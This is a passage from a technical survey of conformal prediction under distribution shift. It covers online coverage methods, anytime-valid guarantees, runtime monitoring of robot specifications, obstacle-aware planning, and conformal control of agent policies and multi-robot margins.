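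Liang and colleagues ran DriftOCP and ACI on four simulated streams with a 90% target. In the first, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 at step 4,000 and to 3.5 at step 7,000. In the second, the model's bias grew steadily until it reached 20. In the third, the noise grew gradually, and in the fourth, nothing changed. In the paper's plots, the best step size for ACI differed between streams. DriftOCP used the same alarm level on all four, and its regret was comparable to that of ACI with the best step size for each stream. The paper doesn't compare DriftOCP with DtACI or the strongly adaptive method, which also avoid a single fixed step size.

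A second version of the algorithm retrains the model on all past data and calibrates it on the latest round. Its guarantee requires a stable training procedure. This means that replacing one of m training examples changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by m. In simulations where the mean or spread of the inputs changed twice, this version produced narrower intervals and steadier coverage than a model trained only once.

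Even a regret of almost zero doesn't guarantee informative sets. For example, if all answers lie between 0 and 1, dividing this range into 1,000 strips and keeping the first 90% of each gives a set that covers about 90% of answers under any reasonably smooth density, without using any data. Liang and colleagues therefore prove their lower bound for the second version only for sets made up of a limited number of intervals.

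### An unforeseen shift at the next step

None of these methods guarantees coverage at each individual step. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves that such a guarantee is impossible with bounded sets unless the user assumes something about the shift.

If a method's set at step t is always bounded, some number M is large enough that the set lies between −M and M with probability at least 99%. A second data stream can have the same distribution up to and including the input at step t, but draw the answer at that step from a normal distribution centred far above M. The method receives data with the same distribution in both streams before it produces the set, so the set is just as likely to lie between −M and M in the second stream, where a set in that range almost certainly misses the answer. The same argument works for any other probability below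 one.

A similar argument applies to classifiers. If a prediction set leaves out even one label, the next answer could be that label.

A better model or a faster update rule can't solve this problem, because the past data don't distinguish the two streams. The worst-case methods in the earlier sections avoid it by assuming a shift budget, which excludes streams like the second one. Without a shift budget, a user must accept either a guarantee that holds only on average over many steps or uninformative sets.

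### Averages that hold at any stopping time

One miss raises the average miss rate over T steps by at most 1/T, so a guarantee on the average can still hold after an unforeseen shift. Fang therefore seeks a guarantee for averages that holds at any stopping time, which is a time that may depend on the data so far. For example, an engineer might review a forecasting system whenever it has missed three times in a row. A guarantee for one fixed date doesn't cover such reviews, because someone who checks often enough will eventually find a time when the miss rate is high. An anytime-valid guarantee covers them because it holds at all steps simultaneously.

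Fang also distinguishes the observed misses from the true miss rate, the probability that a set will miss given everything known when the method produced it. A risky set may cover the answer by luck. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average true miss rate never exceeds α.

If S(t) is the number of misses up to step t, adding up ACI's updates gives a working level of α + γ(αt − S(t)) for the next step. Fang changes this to

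α + γ(αt − C(t) − B).

Here C(t) is the number of misses plus a margin for random variation. The margin is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the true miss rates never exceeds C(t). The buffer B is at least α/γ − α + c, where c is the most that C can increase in one step.

The proof shows that C(t) never exceeds αt. If the working level at step t is positive, the formula implies that C(t − 1) is less than αt − c. One step adds at most c, so C(t) stays below αt even after a miss. If the level is zero or negative, the method outputs an infinite set, which can't miss, and C doesn't change. The sum of the true miss rates is therefore at most αt at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever shifts occur.

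This guarantee requires many infinite sets at the start. With α = δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and the margin that gave the narrowest intervals in the tests, the first finite set comes at step 310 at the earliest. Any method with this guarantee must output an infinite set with probability at least 95% at each of the first 19 steps, because one miss in 19 steps already puts the average miss rate above 5%.

Fang tested the method on 500 simulated streams of 10,000 steps, with a 95% coverage target. The average error shifted by two standard deviations after step 4,000. After step 7,000, the shift disappeared, but the noise tripled and the effect of one input changed sign. Because the streams were simulated, Fang could calculate the true miss rates exactly. A second version of the method guarantees the average miss rate over a recent window instead of the whole stream. The table shows the median, across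 streams, of the highest average miss rate at any point, and the downside of each guarantee.

| Period of the average | Highest average, fixed level | Highest average, ACI | Highest average, Fang | Infinite sets, steps 1–4,000 | Infinite sets after step 7,000 | Extra width over ACI after step 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream so far | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| Latest half | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 46% | 7% | 13% |
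| Last 500 steps | 27.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 96% | 96% | 27% |

Over the whole stream, the stronger guarantee has little downside after the initial period. ACI exceeded 5% in almost every stream, but its highest average was 6.0% even when the data never shifted. The excess therefore seems to come mostly from ordinary fluctuations rather than a failure to adapt.

The guarantee for the last 500 steps is useless in practice. The safety margin depends on the whole history and keeps growing, but a 5% miss rate allows only 25 misses in 500 steps. The method therefore outputs at most about 25 finite sets in any 500 steps, so that all of them could miss without breaking the limit, and the rest are infinite. ACI has no such guarantee, but its miss rate in the worst 500 steps was typically 7.5%. Fang recommends windows that grow with the stream or, for users who need a fixed window, a limited monitoring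 period.

A guarantee at a stopping time still covers only the average miss rate up to that time. If the engineer reviews the system just after a sudden shift, the average may be below 5% while the current set is almost certain to miss. Fang suggests that users willing to limit the size or frequency of shifts could replace the infinite sets with wide but finite ones.

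## Robots and agents that act on the sets

When a machine acts on its prediction sets, a set that misses the true value can cause a collision, and an oversized set can stop the machine from doing its job. The right guarantee depends on how serious each failure is.

### Monitoring a robot during a run

Engineers often design robots in a simulator, where they can produce thousands of runs, and then use the robots in conditions that differ from the simulation. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) calibrates on simulated runs and treats the gap between simulation and reality as a shift of limited size.

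Their monitor predicts whether a robot will meet a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. STL combines simple conditions with words such as "always", "eventually" and "and". One specification in the paper requires an aircraft to stay at or above 60 feet from time step 0 to 105. Another requires a robot arm to bring a box near a human inspector before putting it in its place, and to keep to a speed limit while near the inspector.

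STL also assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the specification with room to spare. For the aircraft, the value is its lowest height minus 60. For requirements joined by "and", it is the smallest of their values.

1. Train a model on simulated runs to predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
2. On other simulated runs, subtract the true robustness value from the predicted one. This difference is the score, and it is large when the prediction was too optimistic.
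3. Choose a shift budget and find the worst-case quantile of the scores.
4. During a real run, predict the rest of the run and subtract this quantile from the predicted robustness value. The result is a lower limit that holds with probability at least 1 − α.

If the limit is positive, the monitor clears the run. With α = 0.2, at most 20% of all runs are cleared and then fail. The failure rate among cleared runs can be higher. If the monitor clears half the runs, up to 40% of those could fail.

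This limit doesn't show which condition is at risk of being violated. A second version of the monitor therefore gives a separate limit for each condition at each future step, and all these limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. This version is easier to interpret but more conservative.

### The gap between simulation and reality

For the aircraft test, Zhao and colleagues took one simulated flight and added random noise to its height at every step. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the "simulated" flights and 3.5 feet in the "real" ones. The monitor observed 100 steps and predicted the next five. With a total variation budget of 0.142 and an 80% target, the threshold was the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 scores instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust threshold reached the target. The paper shows the coverage in histograms without giving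 exact rates. The second version reached 80% even with an ordinary threshold, because it was already conservative.

In the robot arm test, also run entirely in a simulator, the box's starting position shifted by one centimetre in each of two directions. The budgets were 0.051 for the first version and 0.076 for the second, which again covered more than 80% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the budgets by comparing scores from 800 to 1,000 runs on each side of the shift. A user with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly. They present the estimates as a way to validate the method and suggest treating the budget as a tuning parameter in practice.

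Deriving a budget from engineering knowledge can work well or fail completely. For the arm, about 9.75% of the new starting positions lie outside the old range, so a budget of 0.0975 is enough if nothing else has changed. The user can find this budget without real runs. For the aircraft, small differences in noise add up over 106 steps, and we calculate a total variation distance of about 0.74 between whole flights. A budget that large exceeds α, so the threshold would be infinite and the monitor would never clear a flight.

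At a stricter target of 95%, even the arm's estimated budget of 0.051 rules out a finite threshold. A chi-squared budget for whole runs doesn't help, because some of the new starting positions never occurred in the simulation, which makes the divergence infinite.

### Planning around moving obstacles

A planner uses its prediction sets to choose a path, whereas a monitor only raises an alarm. In *When Environments Shift*, the planner predicts where other vehicles will be over the next few steps, draws a circle around each predicted position and looks for a path that avoids the circles. It carries out the first step of the plan, then plans again.

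Each trip's score is its largest prediction error over all vehicles, planning times and steps ahead, with each error divided by its typical size σ. A 90% target therefore means that in at least 90% of trips, every vehicle stays within its circles throughout. With an ordinary threshold C, each circle has radius σC. To allow for a changed environment, the planner increases the radius to σ(C + r), where r is the most the scores may move, as in the local part of a Lévy–Prokhorov set. With σ = 0.5 metres, C = 1.2 and r = 0.3, the radius grows from 0.60 to 0.75 metres.

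If all calibration data come from one environment, the budget r has to cover the whole change to the new one, and the circles may become very large. The paper limits their size by training a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for a given value of some observable quantity, such as traffic density. During a trip, the planner measures this quantity, generates errors for the measured value and calibrates on them, so r only has to cover the difference between synthetic and real errors.

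The paper gives two ways to estimate r. The first compares the synthetic errors with errors from a few real trips in the same environment. The second uses the generative model's accuracy to bound the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square average of how far the scores move. But the formula for the circles requires a bound on the longest move. If 1% of scores move by 10 units and the rest don't move, the average is 1 but the longest move is 10. The second estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that the circles are large enough. For an environment without data, the planner uses data from the most similar known environments, which adds another assumption.

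The experiments simulated a car in a two-lane corridor with one oncoming vehicle in its lane and another vehicle in the other lane. In ten test environments, the other vehicles drifted sideways by different amounts. The generative model had trained on five of these environments. The paper plots safety and coverage and describes them in words, without stating collision rates:

- With fixed calibration data and no added margin, safety violations were frequent when the car planned only once, at the start.
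- Synthetic data without an added margin still led to some violations.
- With either estimate of r, safety was nearly perfect and coverage reached 90% in all ten environments.

Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage got worse. Collisions happened only when a vehicle ended up far outside its circle, so leaving the circle was often harmless.

The paper concludes that the margins are not overly conservative, but it reports no travel times to support this. Its safety guarantee also assumes that the planner finds a path at every step. If the circles around two vehicles block both lanes, no path exists and the guarantee no longer applies. Overly large margins can therefore reduce safety as well as increase travel time.

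Planning took less than half a second on average when it included generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, compared with 0.042 seconds for planning alone. The paper describes this as fast enough for real-time use, although the simulated car moves in steps of 0.125 seconds.

### Limiting a shift that the agent causes

The planner's guarantee doesn't account for other drivers reacting to the car, which the paper leaves to future work. An agent's decisions can shift the data it later sees, but the agent can sometimes calculate its own contribution to that shift exactly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to limit the shift instead of guessing its size.

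A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose an agent has a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy π that promises better results but is untested. Prinster and colleagues cap the likelihood ratio π/π₀ at a number β and rescale the probabilities to sum to one:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. In the table's example, an agent's familiar designs fail 1% of the time, its variants 5% and its novel designs 40%.

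| Policy | Familiar | Variant | Novel | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3.6% |
| β = 1.2 | 29% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| β = 4 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| New | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25.6% |

A user who accepts a 10% failure rate would want β = 1.2, but the agent has to estimate the failure rates from the safe policy's past actions, weighting each action by π_β/π₀. Choosing the least conservative policy whose estimated failure rate is acceptable would favour policies whose risk is underestimated by chance.

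The method therefore tests values of β in increasing order. At each value, it adds up the weighted failures, counting the next action as a failure with the largest weight it could have. It stops when the total first exceeds the accepted risk, and uses the last value that passed. It stops there even if a larger β would pass, because the risk doesn't always increase with β.

This precaution matters most when data are scarce. With 99 past actions in the example, the next action has a weight of about 3.4% at β = 1.2, which is about a third of the permitted 10%. Under the unrestricted new policy, its weight would be about 10.8%, so the test would fail even if no past action had failed.

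The agent chooses each action by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β π₀/π), and draws again if it rejects it. This avoids calculating the rescaling factor, which would require a sum over every possible action, or every possible text for a language model. With β = 1.2, the agent accepts every familiar design, 60% of variants and 10% of novel designs, and needs about three draws per action.

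For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. If α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5% rather than 10%. The proof also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds of policy changes, so the experiments approximate them.

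The method assumes a stationary environment, in which the situations that arise and the consequences of each action stay the same. If a medical assistant starts receiving questions about a new disease, the ratio between its policies does not correct for this change. The guarantee is also marginal, so it may not hold for a particular patient.

### Medical answers and sequence design

*Conformal Policy Control* includes a medical test that limits the average share of false claims in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. The test uses a related method from the paper, which removes claims below a confidence threshold instead of changing a policy. Raising the threshold can remove true claims and so increase the share that are false, which ordinary conformal methods don't account for. Over 25 random splits, the new method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target and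 retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Because the splits were random, this is not a test under distribution shift.

The molecule design test uses policy control, but on synthetic functions that imitate the structure of molecule design problems. A small language model proposed 32-symbol sequences, some of them infeasible, and learned from the results over several rounds. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Policy control kept the share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

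In a third test, a learner chose which records to label for training, with a 20% limit on choices that broke a constraint. The method stayed within the limit on three data sets. On some of them, the trained model was more accurate than one trained without the limit.

### Margins that change their own calibration data

Capping a likelihood ratio works only if the agent chooses its actions at random. A robot that always steers around an obstacle by a fixed margin takes a different path when the margin changes, and the likelihood ratio between the old and new paths is infinite. The robot's sensors may still make different errors on the new path, so the data used to set the new margin may already be out of date.

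*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses this for teams of robots. The team runs a batch of missions with its current margins, and each mission provides one score for each type of robot. If one of five robots of a type is allowed to exceed its margin, the score is the fourth smallest of their five errors. Only the missions have to be independent, so the errors of robots on the same mission may depend on each other.

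The method then takes a high quantile q of the mission scores and allows for the effect of changing the margin. It assumes a known sensitivity κ, such that changing the margin from r to r′ raises the score of any mission by at most κ|r′ − r|. With one type of robot, the new margin must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

This is the same argument as for an attacker who can raise a score by a limited amount, except that here the team chooses the size of the change. If r = 1 metre, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.5, the smallest permitted margin is 0.87 metres instead of 0.8. The next batch of missions can reduce it further.

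If q is above the current margin and κ is 1 or more, no margin satisfies the inequality, because each increase in the margin could raise the errors by at least as much. The team then returns to a conservative initial margin, which the user must already know to be safe.

The guarantee is calibration-conditional. For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, each batch needs at least 22 missions, however many robots take part. The confidence applies to one update and one type of robot, so the chance of at least one bad margin grows with each update. The user also has to derive κ from the robots' dynamics and algorithms, and setting it too low voids the guarantee.

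### The price of misses and of caution

The costs of a miss and of too much caution differ greatly between these systems.

| System | Cost of a miss | Cost of too much caution |
|---|---|---|
| Robot monitor | A cleared run fails | A good run stops |
| Vehicle planner | Possibly a collision | A detour, or no path at all |
| Filter for medical answers | A patient reads a false claim | A true claim is missing |
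| Sequence design | A wasted evaluation | Slower discovery |
| Robot team | Too many robots exceed their margins | Unnecessarily wide margins |

In sequence design, each infeasible proposal wastes about the same amount, so a limit of 60% can be sensible and a time-averaged guarantee would be enough. For the vehicle planner, any miss could cause a collision, and an infinite prediction set leaves it no path to take. *When Environments Shift* rejects adaptive methods because they don't ensure safety at each moment.

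Its 90% target still allows a miss in one trip out of ten. A target of 99.9% would need at least 999 calibration scores, which the generative model can easily produce. But the margin would then depend on how well the model reproduces the rarest errors, and a few real trips aren't enough to check that.
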